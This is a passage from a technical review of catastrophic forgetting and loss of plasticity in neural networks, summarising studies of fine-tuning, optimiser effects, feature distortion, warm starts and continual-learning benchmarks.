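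A larger experiment with 50,000 maths examples gave the same result for two of three models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning cut the probability of the four letters from 0.954 to 0.201, and masking above 1.8 left it at 0.200. In Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.981 to 0.399, or to 0.385 with masking. When the scoring program searched the whole response for an answer, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.1%, so fine-tuning had made the model much less likely to answer with a letter but had removed little of the knowledge behind its answers.

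The separation was less clear in Llama-3.2-3B, because masking raised the letters' probability from 0.371 to 0.455. The evidence that masking prevents collisions is also weak at ordinary learning rates. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on an instruction-following test from 42.1% to 27.0% without masking, and to 26.8% with masking above 1.8.

Changing the response format had a much larger effect on erosion. The researchers taught models to answer MMLU with a letter after the labels "Question" and "Answer", then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with either the same labels or "Problem" and "Result". The table shows how often the models still gave a letter when asked in the original format.

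| Model | Before maths training | After, same labels | After, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 44.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 68.6% | 100% |

The models learned maths in every case. However, using different labels mostly moved the damage to another format. When asked in the "Problem" and "Result" format, the protected Qwen3-4B gave a letter only 13.3% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Protection was also weaker in models that had already had instruction training. One of these fell from 85.9% to zero with matching labels and to 32.1% with different ones.

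### Old answers that lose probability but keep their order

Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) give independent evidence for this kind of forgetting in *A Step Towards Forgetting*. In 18 runs, they trained three small language models to label the sentiment of a text and then the topic of news articles. They split the loss on the old task into two parts, one for the probability the model gave to the old answer words as a group and one for its ability to choose correctly among them. The group's probability fell in all 18 runs, while the ability to choose improved in 16. In three runs of one model, final accuracy on the old task was zero when the model could answer with any word in its vocabulary, but between 63% and 81% when it could choose only between the two old answers.

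Their results also limit what the one-step derivation can explain. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients instead of the current one alone. Ruscio and colleagues replayed 13 runs update by update. In every run, the stored gradients tended to lower the probability of the old answers, while the current gradient tended to raise it. An update can therefore harm the old task even when the two tasks' current gradients agree. In longer runs, clearing the stored gradients partway through lowered the final loss on the old task.

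### Tokens that the new data leave out

Some old answers may lose probability simply because their tokens never occur in the new data. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in language models to this cause. Each token t has its own row of weights in the readout, called its output embedding. On a training example with correct token y and features h, the gradient for that row is

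(p_t − 1) h if t = y, and p_t h otherwise

where p_t is the token's current probability. A step on the correct token moves its row towards h. A token that is absent from the new data never gets this pull, and at every position a small push moves its row away from h.

These pushes are tiny because p_t is tiny, but Adam makes them matter. It divides the running average of a weight's gradients, m, by their typical size, √v, plus a small constant ε:

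step = −η × m / (√v + ε)

If a weight's gradient always has the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size, so they largely cancel when the update divides one by the other, however small the gradient. With gradients of 10⁻⁷, the step is 91% of the full learning rate at the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, but 0.1% at an ε of 10⁻⁴. Han and colleagues therefore used the larger ε for the readout only, which nearly stops updates to the rows of absent tokens and doesn't change the training of the other layers.

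The change was tested on eight models trained on Korean text. Forgetting was measured as the average rise in loss, in nats per token, on English text and code.

| Model | Forgetting, ordinary training | Forgetting, larger ε | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
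| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

The models learned Korean at least as well as before. Two rows have caveats. Pythia-160M collapsed at the learning rate that was best for the new task, and the change did not help at that rate, so its figures come from a lower one. Pythia-410M varied greatly between runs. With six runs instead of three, the share removed was only 32.7%, and the model learned Korean slightly less well.

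Freezing experiments support the idea that the output embeddings are a source of forgetting. Holding the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients at their original values reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% in five models, without impairing learning. Freezing the same number of weights in the layers between the input and output embeddings reduced it by at most 12.3%. The researchers could also rank new datasets by how much forgetting they would cause, before training on them, by counting how often the old text used tokens that were rare in the new data. For Pythia-1.4B, these tokens made up 34% of the old text when the new data was maths, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean. Forgetting rose in the same order, from 0.056 to 0.083 to 0.512 nats.

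The absent-token account explains much less when the new data use familiar vocabulary. When three models were fine-tuned on English instructions, the larger ε removed only 5.6% to 14.6% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed more of it, but the models also learned less of the new task. Even in the Korean experiments, repairing the embeddings after training recovered under 5%, because other weights had by then changed to compensate for the drift.

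### Fast suppression and slow drift

Much of this early damage changes the model's answers but leaves the features behind them largely intact. Palit and colleagues, whose model recovered old facts without seeing them again, explain how this can happen. In their simplified model, a training step on a new fact shifts the hidden activity for an old fact in proportion to how similar their inputs are. Because all the inputs share some structure, the activity for the old facts shifts together towards the answers common in the new data. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the model still stores them even though it can't produce them. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with those too, and training partly reverses it. Smaller shifts specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. In a pretrained language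 model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of the old facts.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked the slow part of forgetting for longer. They trained models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped generating sequences that used the omitted rules, but could still interpret those rules in a prompt. The models' features for the omitted rules began to change only after orders of magnitude more training.

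Luo and colleagues attribute the late change to noise in the updates, which keeps moving the weights even after the model has adapted to the new data. In their experiments, halving the learning rate doubled the time until the behaviour disappeared but quadrupled the time until the features drifted. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made the drift happen sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it.

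## What does fine-tuning on a first task do to the features later tasks need?

Fine-tuning can change a feature without destroying it. A feature can be represented as a vector in activation space, which training can rotate, lengthen or shorten. Masip and colleagues attribute both repairable and lasting forgetting to these changes.

### Features that turn, overlap or fade

Readout misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on another task rotates a feature but leaves its readout where it was. Suppose a feature for fur is a vector of length 1 and its readout is the same vector. The reading is their inner product, which is 1. If fine-tuning rotates the feature by 60 degrees, the reading falls to cos 60° = 0.5, so the network responds to a furry animal as if it had half as much fur. A new readout along the feature's new direction restores the reading to 1 and picks up no more noise than the old one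 did.

Overlap between features is harder to repair. If fine-tuning draws the fur feature to within 10 degrees of a feature for feathers, a readout for fur that ignores feathers must be at right angles to the feather direction. It picks up only sin 10° = 0.17 of the fur signal per unit of its length, so it has to be about 5.8 times as long as before to give a reading of 1. The longer readout also multiplies any random variation along its direction by about 5.8. At zero degrees, every readout that responds to fur responds just as strongly to feathers, and no later layer can separate them.

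Masip and colleagues measure how much room a feature has to itself by its *allocated capacity*:

C_i = (φ_i · φ_i)² / sum over all features j of (φ_i · φ_j)²

Here φ_i is the arrow for feature i. The sum includes the feature itself, so the capacity is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all the others. For two features of length 1, the formula and the readout calculation give these values:

| Angle between features | Allocated capacity of each | Length of readout needed |
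|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 30° | 0.57 | 2 |
| 10° | 0.51 | 5.8 |
| 0° | 0.50 | None works |

The capacity falls by less than 0.01 between 10 degrees and zero, although separating the features goes from requiring a long readout to being impossible. Masip and colleagues also write that a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be at right angles to all others. This is too strict for two features, as the longer readouts in the table show. It is closer to the truth in a layer with many more features than dimensions, where a readout generally can't avoid all the other features at once, however long it is.

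A feature fades when its arrow gets shorter. If the feature overlaps with no others, fading doesn't reduce its capacity unless the arrow shrinks to zero. But if one of two features 60 degrees apart shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops from 0.80 to 0.50, while the other's rises to 0.94. A feature can therefore lose capacity without changing, if the features it overlaps with grow.

### Which features a new task moves

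To work out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues use a simplified linear model in which training adjusts the feature arrows directly. The average step on a new task changes feature i by

Δφ_i = −η × (average of error × activity of feature i) × w

where w is the new task's readout and the error is output minus target. If a feature never occurs in the new data, its activity is zero and it doesn't move. The main exception is weight decay, which shrinks unused features along with everything else. A feature that does occur moves along the new readout, whatever the old task needs from it. A network with many readouts leaves fewer directions in which an old feature is safe.

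In simulations with 80 features represented in 20 dimensions and five tasks in sequence, forgetting, measured as the average share of earlier performance lost, was close to zero when the tasks used separate features. When all tasks shared the same features, it was 0.21 if the features had the same meaning in each task, 0.33 if they had opposite meanings, and 0.36 if the old features were present but irrelevant to the new task. The proposed explanation for the slightly greater forgetting with irrelevant features is that the new task still requires a feature whose meaning has reversed, but does nothing to keep an irrelevant one in place.

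Linear probes showed how much of this was repairable. When the tasks shared features with the same meaning, a probe lost almost nothing. The feature vectors had grown about 44% longer, so the old readout, which was fitted to the shorter vectors, gave values that were too high. In an intermediate case, with half the features shared, the old readout lost 0.26 and a probe lost 0.12. When the shared features had opposite meanings, a probe still lost 0.16, although the features had gained both length and capacity. The researchers suggest that the old readout had relied on particular overlaps cancelling each other out, and that the new task had rearranged them. If so, a feature's capacity doesn't fully determine whether an old task is recoverable.

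Nobody knows the feature arrows of a real network in advance, so Masip and colleagues estimated them. They trained a small vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two categories each. They then used a crosscoder, which finds one set of features shared across several saved versions of a network and gives each feature a separate arrow in each version.

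When each task had its own readout, the most important features of earlier tasks mainly faded, and their overlap changed little. The researchers then built readouts from the features' current directions, which should have restored accuracy if misalignment were the whole problem. Accuracy recovered for the first task but only marginally for the others. In the class-incremental setting, by contrast, features lost more capacity because of overlap. These results come from one small architecture, and a crosscoder only approximates the features a network uses. Many of the features it identified as important for the first task represented backgrounds such as grass and asphalt.

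### How a random readout distorts good features

Fine-tuning on a new task often starts with a pretrained network and a new, randomly initialized readout. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this starting point can damage good pretrained features.

This damage requires at least two layers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) gives the exact result of fine-tuning a single linear layer to zero training error. The weights take the new task's values in every direction that the new data cover and keep their pretrained values in all other directions, so any of those that were correct remain correct. In a network with features and a readout, however, all directions share the readout, so a change that improves the fit in one direction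 can worsen it in another.

For example, a network with two inputs might need to output their sum, x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has given it one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with the ideal weights b₁ = b₂ = 1. The network multiplies this feature by a readout weight v to get its output, so the correct v is 1. Fine-tuning then starts from v = 0 and uses a single example, the input (1, 0) with target 1.

The error is large at first because the readout is wrong. The gradient for each feature weight is the error times v times the input, so b₂ gets no gradient because its input is always zero. Training raises v, and once v is above zero, it also raises b₁. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1, which happens before v reaches its correct value. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant during training, which determines the end point. The network now gives the right answer on the training example, but on the input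 (0, 1) it outputs v × b₂ = 0.79 instead of 1.

| Starting readout | Final v | Final b₁ | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 1 (trained first) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the remedy Kumar and colleagues recommend, which is to train only the readout first (linear probing) and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, linear probing reduces the error to zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights.

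They prove a more general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect, the new readout starts out random and the new data leave enough directions uncovered, then at every point in training the fine-tuned network has some error on data that extend into those directions. Stopping early therefore can't prevent the problem. Probing alone does far better on such data as the pretrained features approach perfection. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on familiar data, because probing can't correct them. The proof that probing first protects the features assumes that they are perfect.

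They then tested deep image networks on ten datasets that differed from the training data. In one test, the networks trained on black bears and sloth bears and had to recognise brown bears and polar bears as bears. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and had to classify images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
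|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets, and the two exceptions were built to resemble the training data closely. Even with the stopping point and learning rate chosen using the shifted data, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing. The results also depended on the quality of the pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning beat probing on shifted animal images by 71% to 66%.

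The accuracy results fit the theory better than the feature measurements do. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The shifted images' features therefore moved 89% as far as the familiar ones, but in the linear model, features in directions the training data doesn't cover don't move at all. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001, which is clearer evidence that the starting readout drives the change.

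These experiments show that fine-tuned features work less well on unfamiliar examples of the same task. This suggests a problem for a later task with similar inputs, but none of the experiments tested this by training a network on a later task.

### When probing first does not prevent distortion

Probing first works in the example because the new task needs only the old features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a task that needs one additional feature. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their summed input is negative and the sum itself otherwise. After pretraining, it has all but one of the features in the target function, plus a spare unit with tiny weights that point in a random direction.

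A readout trained at this stage compensates for the missing feature by giving the old features the wrong weights. As the network learns the new feature during fine-tuning, those weights have to change again and the old features change with them, so probing first only delays the distortion.

Boursier and Flammarion instead train the readout much faster than the features. In the theoretical limit, the readout refits completely after every tiny change in the features. Because the spare unit's weights are so small, the readout gives it a large output weight, which produces a strong gradient on the unit. The spare unit then turns quickly towards the missing feature while the pretrained units hardly move.

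This procedure provably finds the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, d, however many features the network already has. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d examples. The proof assumes that pretraining learned the old features exactly, that all the features are at right angles to each other, and that d is at least on the order of m². It also takes the limit where the spare unit's initial size goes to zero. The result therefore shows that a network can add a feature without damaging the old ones, but it doesn't establish that ordinary networks will do so.

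In simulations, the network had 500 inputs, 20 old features and one new feature, and it trained on 4,000 examples. Probing first did well early on, and its error on new examples was lowest after 160 passes through the data, but by then the network hadn't properly learned the new feature. After 5,000 passes it had partly learned the new feature, but its error was higher and its old features were about as distorted as after ordinary fine-tuning. Performance suffered even when the learned weights were only about 4 degrees away from the correct ones, a cosine similarity of roughly 0.997.

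When the readout's learning rate was 1,000 times the features', the network learned the new feature with almost no distortion, though it needed many more passes. A penalty for moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values also worked well. The pattern was similar in a network that had actually been pretrained instead of having its features set by hand, except that probing first caused less distortion there than ordinary fine-tuning.

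These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues. Large image networks may already have had most of the features their new tasks needed, and if so, a probed readout would have needed little correction. Boursier and Flammarion tested only small two-layer networks on artificial data, so we don't know how often a missing feature causes this problem in large models.

### When the first task leaves too little for the next

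A classifier needs to separate only the categories in its own task. If training continues after it gets every training example right, the features of examples in the same category often converge towards a single point. Researchers call this *neural collapse*, and it removes differences within a category that a later task may need.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, give an extreme example. Suppose a network learns to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five, "animals" and "objects", and maps every image in a group to the same point. A new readout is then trained on the frozen features to name all ten kinds. For each point, it can do no better than always name one of the five kinds mapped there, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%. In real networks, Hui and colleagues found that the features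 of training images often collapsed almost completely, but those of new images never did.

Even partial collapse was associated with worse transfer. One network was trained to tell odd digits from even ones, and another to tell animals from objects. Copies saved during training were then fine-tuned, including their features, to recognise the ten digits or eight kinds of animal and object. Copies whose training examples had collapsed more reached lower accuracy on the finer task, even with the best of several learning rates. But these copies had generally also trained for longer, so collapse may not be the whole cause. The copies were compared with each other, not with a fresh network, so the result doesn't establish loss of plasticity as this report defines it.

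Two years earlier, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) described a related problem in language models in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*. In what they call *representational collapse*, fine-tuning degrades features that were useful for many tasks and leaves a narrower set suited to the current one. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, then froze it and trained new readouts for six other language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions meant the same thing.

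Ordinary fine-tuning left worse features for all six tasks than methods that discourage large changes. One of these methods adds small random noise to the input and penalises any resulting change in the output. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on three more tasks in sequence and tested its features on the original sentiment task after each one. Probe accuracy declined with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their methods. The six-task comparison only ranks fine-tuning methods against one another, so it doesn't measure how much useful information each one removed from the original model.

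### A shortcut that made relearning slower than starting afresh

Masarczyk, Trzciński and Ostaszewski (2023) provide more direct evidence, in *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features*, that one task can damage plasticity. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 until the networks classified every training image correctly. They then put a small coloured square in the corner of each image, with a different colour for each category, and left the rest of the image and its label unchanged. They trained the networks on these images for another 160 passes.

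Although the networks could have kept using what they knew about cats and trucks, they came to rely on the coloured squares in the images, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell to chance. This probably happened because training can still lower the loss after accuracy is perfect, by making the right answers more confident, and the colour of a square is the easiest clue to use. The networks also forgot when only a modest share of the images had squares.

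The researchers then removed the squares and trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 again. Although the network had learned this task before, it learned more slowly than a network with fresh random weights and had lower accuracy after the same amount of training. This meets the definition of loss of plasticity, and it happened after a single intermediate task.

Features changed considerably even in the early layers, whereas in the experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues most of the change was near the output. Almost every layer also used fewer directions to represent ordinary images. Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that this loss of directions made relearning harder, but they didn't test the explanation. A later section covers the evidence on feature rank over long sequences of tasks. The shortcut was unusually strong, since a square's colour always identified the correct answer. Weaker shortcuts occur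 in real data, for example when a mark on a medical scan happens to correlate with a diagnosis.

### Learning specialised features before they are needed

If tasks do less damage when they use separate features, a network that develops features for a task early might remember that task better. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), using language models with 135 million and one billion parameters. They pretrained each model on general web text, trained it on a target task, and then fine-tuned it on different data. In one sequence, the target data were texts about music and the final data were about chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed the target data into the pretraining text.

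In the most controlled experiments, which used the smaller model, the target dataset had 30 to 300 million tokens and pretraining used about 10 billion, so the target data made up at most about 3% of the pretraining text. Early exposure to this data made almost no difference to the models' loss on the target task immediately after they had trained on it. The benefit appeared only after fine-tuning on chemistry, when models with more early exposure had forgotten less about music.

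Models with early exposure had also seen more target data in total, which might explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every model saw each target example exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Saving all the target data for the second stage gave the best performance right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave better performance after the final fine-tuning. Early exposure gave a better combination of retention and new learning across four sequences of tasks and a wide range of training settings. The one-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern.

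The paper explains this by analysing a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features first and may leave weak ones near zero when pretraining ends. A feature that occurs only in the target data has zero strength in ordinary pretraining, so the network does not learn it then. In this model, a feature that starts the second stage at zero stays there. The network can then improve on the target task only by altering features it shares with other tasks, and later fine-tuning overwrites those changes.

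Early exposure gives the target-only feature some strength during pretraining. If its strength in the target data is β and those data make up a share α of the mixture, its effective strength is αβ, so the network can learn the feature from a small share if β is large. With β = 50 and a learning threshold of 1, for example, any share above 2% is enough. The network can then build on this specialised feature in the second stage. The final task never activates the feature, so the feature receives no gradient from it, as in the best case Masip and colleagues describe. Feng and colleagues prove that in this model early exposure can never make forgetting worse.

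The proof depends on unused features being exactly zero at the start of the second stage. Boursier and Flammarion's spare unit starts with tiny but nonzero weights, and under the right training it learns a new feature. Real language models may also be able to form specialised features after pretraining. Feng and colleagues measured their language models' losses but not their features, so specialised features remain a plausible explanation for the better retention. The method also requires the developer to have the target data before pretraining, so someone who starts from a pretrained model can't use it.

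## How is loss of plasticity measured, and how large is it?

Researchers can measure forgetting by testing a network on its old tasks, but to measure plasticity they have to train it on something new and see how well it learns. They can use the next task in the sequence or train a copy of the network on a separate probing task.

### Performance on each new task

Measuring plasticity by how well a network learns the next task requires no extra training. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), for example, averages accuracy over all the training batches of a task. A network that learns quickly classifies more of the examples in these batches correctly, so the score reflects how fast it learns as well as the accuracy it reaches.

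If the score falls from task to task, the network may have lost plasticity, or the tasks may have become harder. Drawing all the tasks at random from one large pool makes them equally hard on average. Repeating the same tasks also controls for difficulty. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for groups of agents that learn together, repeats its tasks and checks whether the agents level off at a lower reward in later repetitions. Repetition can hide some of the loss, though, because agents that remember a task start with an advantage.

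When tasks get harder, even a perfectly plastic network would lose accuracy, so researchers can train a fresh network on each task for comparison. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, the journal version of their study, using CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They started with five categories and added five at a time, always training on all the data so far so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first, the sequentially trained network did better than networks retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

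### Probing tasks

A probing task stays the same throughout the sequence, so its difficulty can't change. At intervals, researchers copy the network, train the copy on the probing task for a fixed number of steps, record the result and discard the copy. The original then continues training on the sequence.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define the plasticity of weights w as

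P(w) = b − average final loss on random probing tasks, starting from w

Here b is a baseline, such as the loss from always predicting the average target. It cancels out when comparing the trained weights with the initial ones. The copies train for 2,000 steps, enough for a fresh network to solve the task. The target for each input x is a + sin(10⁵ × f(x)), where f is a separate, randomly initialized network. The factor of 10⁵ makes the sine oscillate so quickly that the targets are practically random, so earlier knowledge doesn't help.

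The constant a is the network's current average output. Reinforcement learning tends to move a network's outputs away from zero, where a fresh network's outputs lie, so targets centred on zero would give the fresh network a head start. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this more fully by setting each target to the network's current output on that input plus the sine of a random angle. The squared error then starts at about 0.5 per output whatever the network has learned, and they measure the fraction that training removes.

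Random targets measure how well a network can fit arbitrary answers, which is not what most users need. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) used a real probing task. They trained models on eight languages, then trained copies of them on Vietnamese and measured the area under the validation loss curve. Validation loss is the loss on text held out from training, and a smaller area means it fell sooner or further.

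In this invented example, two networks finish a probing task with the same loss, but one of them learns more slowly:

| Network | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| After many tasks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

With evenly spaced tests, the area is roughly proportional to the average loss, so the second network's area is about 25% larger. Ren and colleagues divide the reference area by the second network's area and call the result *retained plasticity*, which here is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8.

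What these measurements mean depends on the reference model. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare each model with itself after its first cycle through the eight languages, while Ren and colleagues use the model from before the sequence as the reference. Both comparisons can reveal a decline, but neither can show that a newly initialized network would now learn better. A pretrained language model could lose a lot of plasticity and still learn most language tasks faster than a randomly initialized one.

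Different measures can also rank the same two networks differently. Suppose training lowers one network's loss on a new task from 4 to 1 and another's from 1 to 0.5. The first network's loss falls by a larger percentage (75% versus 50%), but the second is better at the task because its final loss is lower.

### Warm starts

A network that has lost plasticity may be unable to fit new training data, or it may fit them perfectly but do worse on examples it hasn't seen. The random probing tasks test only for the first problem. Ash and Adams (2019) gave an early demonstration of the second in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained networks on half of a dataset and then on all of it (a warm start), and compared them with networks trained on all the data from the beginning.

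Both kinds of network could reach the same accuracy on the training images, but the warm-started ones usually did worse on new images. The table gives results with the Adam optimiser for an 18-layer image network (ResNet), a simple three-layer network, and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Network and data | Fresh start | Warm start |
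|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three layers, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Three layers, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The result is surprising because the task never changed. The second stage included all the data from the first, so the network didn't need to unlearn anything or remember examples it no longer saw. Even a few passes through the first half caused damage. When the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, the gap between warm and fresh starts widened as the images accumulated.

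Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that closed the gap. However, the networks then took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights. These settings seem to have worked by erasing the first stage of training, which removes the reason for a warm start.

### Early experience in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. Its data change as its behaviour changes, so even a single task is somewhat like a sequence of tasks. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that such agents can rely too heavily on their first experiences. In an extreme test, an agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run made 100,000 updates on its first 100 data points. It then trained normally on almost a million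 new ones but never recovered.

A poor agent also collects poor data, which could explain the failure without any loss of plasticity. To test this, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that performed badly because it made nine updates for every step in the simulation. They gave its stored data to an identical agent with fresh weights, which quickly learned to run well. So the data were good enough, but the first agent could no longer learn from them.

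Overfitting to early data may not be the only cause. Agents of this kind learn partly from their own estimates of future reward, which can make those estimates grow without limit. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents in simulations with added noise and found that plasticity fell most early in training. In the hardest settings, though, runaway reward estimates did more damage than any gradual loss of plasticity.

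Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied longer sequences. They had Rainbow, an agent designed for Atari video games, cycle through five games, with 20 million frames on each before moving to the next. It played well the first time, but on most games it learned more slowly at each return and reached a lower score, until eventually it hardly improved at all. Forgetting alone can't account for this, because an agent that had forgotten everything but could still learn would do as well as on its first visit. (The "reset agent" in the paper's graphs is exactly this: a copy of the first-visit results, not a separate experiment.)

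Abbas and colleagues also tested smaller changes by cycling the agent through different modes of a single game, and found clear loss of plasticity in only one of three games. In Breakout, performance deteriorated, most of all in modes that gave the player extra control over the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster when it returned to a mode and did better than before. With five runs per experiment, each lasting over a month, they present the results as showing that agents can lose plasticity, not that they always will.

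### Two thousand image tasks

Dohare and colleagues designed a test that avoided the complications of reinforcement learning and included far more tasks than earlier studies. They used 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 700 images per category. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. There are almost half a million possible pairs, so the researchers could draw 2,000 different tasks at random and keep the average difficulty constant.

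For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, 600 from each category, and was then tested on 200 others. It passed through the training images 250 times in batches of 100, for a total of 3,000 updates per task and six million over the sequence. The images were 32 pixels wide. The network had five hidden layers, and its readout weights were reset to zero at every task switch, while the other weights carried over. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times with different sequences of tasks.

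The fall in accuracy from 89% to 77% means the error rate roughly doubled, from 11% to 23%. (In the journal version, the best early accuracy is 88%.) The network could still learn, since chance accuracy is 50%. But a linear network also reaches about 77% on these tasks, so by the end the hidden layers gave the network almost no advantage. The linear network is a steady reference because it consists only of a readout, which is reset at each switch, so it starts every task completely fresh.

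Accuracy eventually declined at all three learning rates in the main results. The highest rate, 0.01, worked best on the first two tasks, but accuracy then fell and ended below the linear level. At the lower rates, accuracy rose over the first tasks, then fell, and finished slightly above that level. One of the researchers reproduced the experiment independently to rule out a programming error. Continual backpropagation, which keeps restarting a few little-used units, prevented the decline.

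### Permuted digits

To test many more conditions, Dohare and colleagues used MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels of every image in the same random way. A fully connected network with random weights has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so every scrambling is equally hard for a fresh network. They trained the network on each image once per task, one image at a time, without signalling when the task changed or resetting the readout. They measured the percentage of images the network classified correctly as they arrived.

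With 2,000 units in each of three hidden layers, accuracy first rose from task to task and then fell steadily over the rest of the 800 tasks. This happened at a range of learning rates. In runs of 150 tasks with layers of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

They then varied how often the scrambling changed, from every 10,000 images to every million, with 48 million images in total. Accuracy fell across tasks even at the slowest rate, where the network trained on only 48 tasks with a million images each.

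### Abrupt and gradual change

All these benchmarks switch tasks suddenly, whereas much of the world changes slowly. A new meaning of a word, for example, usually coexists with the old one for years. If the sudden switch causes the loss of plasticity, the benchmarks exaggerate the problem.

A sudden task switch can do harm through Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. At the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates and the second roughly the last thousand. A network that has memorised its task has tiny gradients. If the task changes and the gradients become large and stay steady, the first average catches up long before the second, and for a while each update is up to about 6.5 times its normal size. Lyle and colleagues had a network memorise random labels for MNIST images and then repeatedly changed the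 labels. Training with Adam's default settings soon became unstable and left most of the hidden units inactive. A larger ε and a second average that covered fewer updates prevented this.

This can't explain the ImageNet result, because Dohare and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum there, which involves no such division. Liu and Mou (2026) ran a broader test in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, comparing sudden and gradual transitions on four benchmarks: images with random labels, images with scrambled pixels, random text pairs, and a cipher whose key changes from task to task. They made transitions gradual either by blending the two tasks' labels or pixels in small steps, or by training on a mixture of examples from both tasks and slowly increasing the new task's share.

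On MNIST images with random labels, sudden changes between tasks reduced accuracy on the training images from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. Accuracy stayed almost perfect when the change was made in steps of 2%, while steps of 50% helped only partly. On the cipher, performance on unseen text fell drastically with sudden changes but held up well with gradual ones. The scrambled images showed a loss of only about 10% over 100 tasks with sudden changes, so gradual change had less to improve. Even with gradual change, accuracy on the random labels dipped slightly after task 35.

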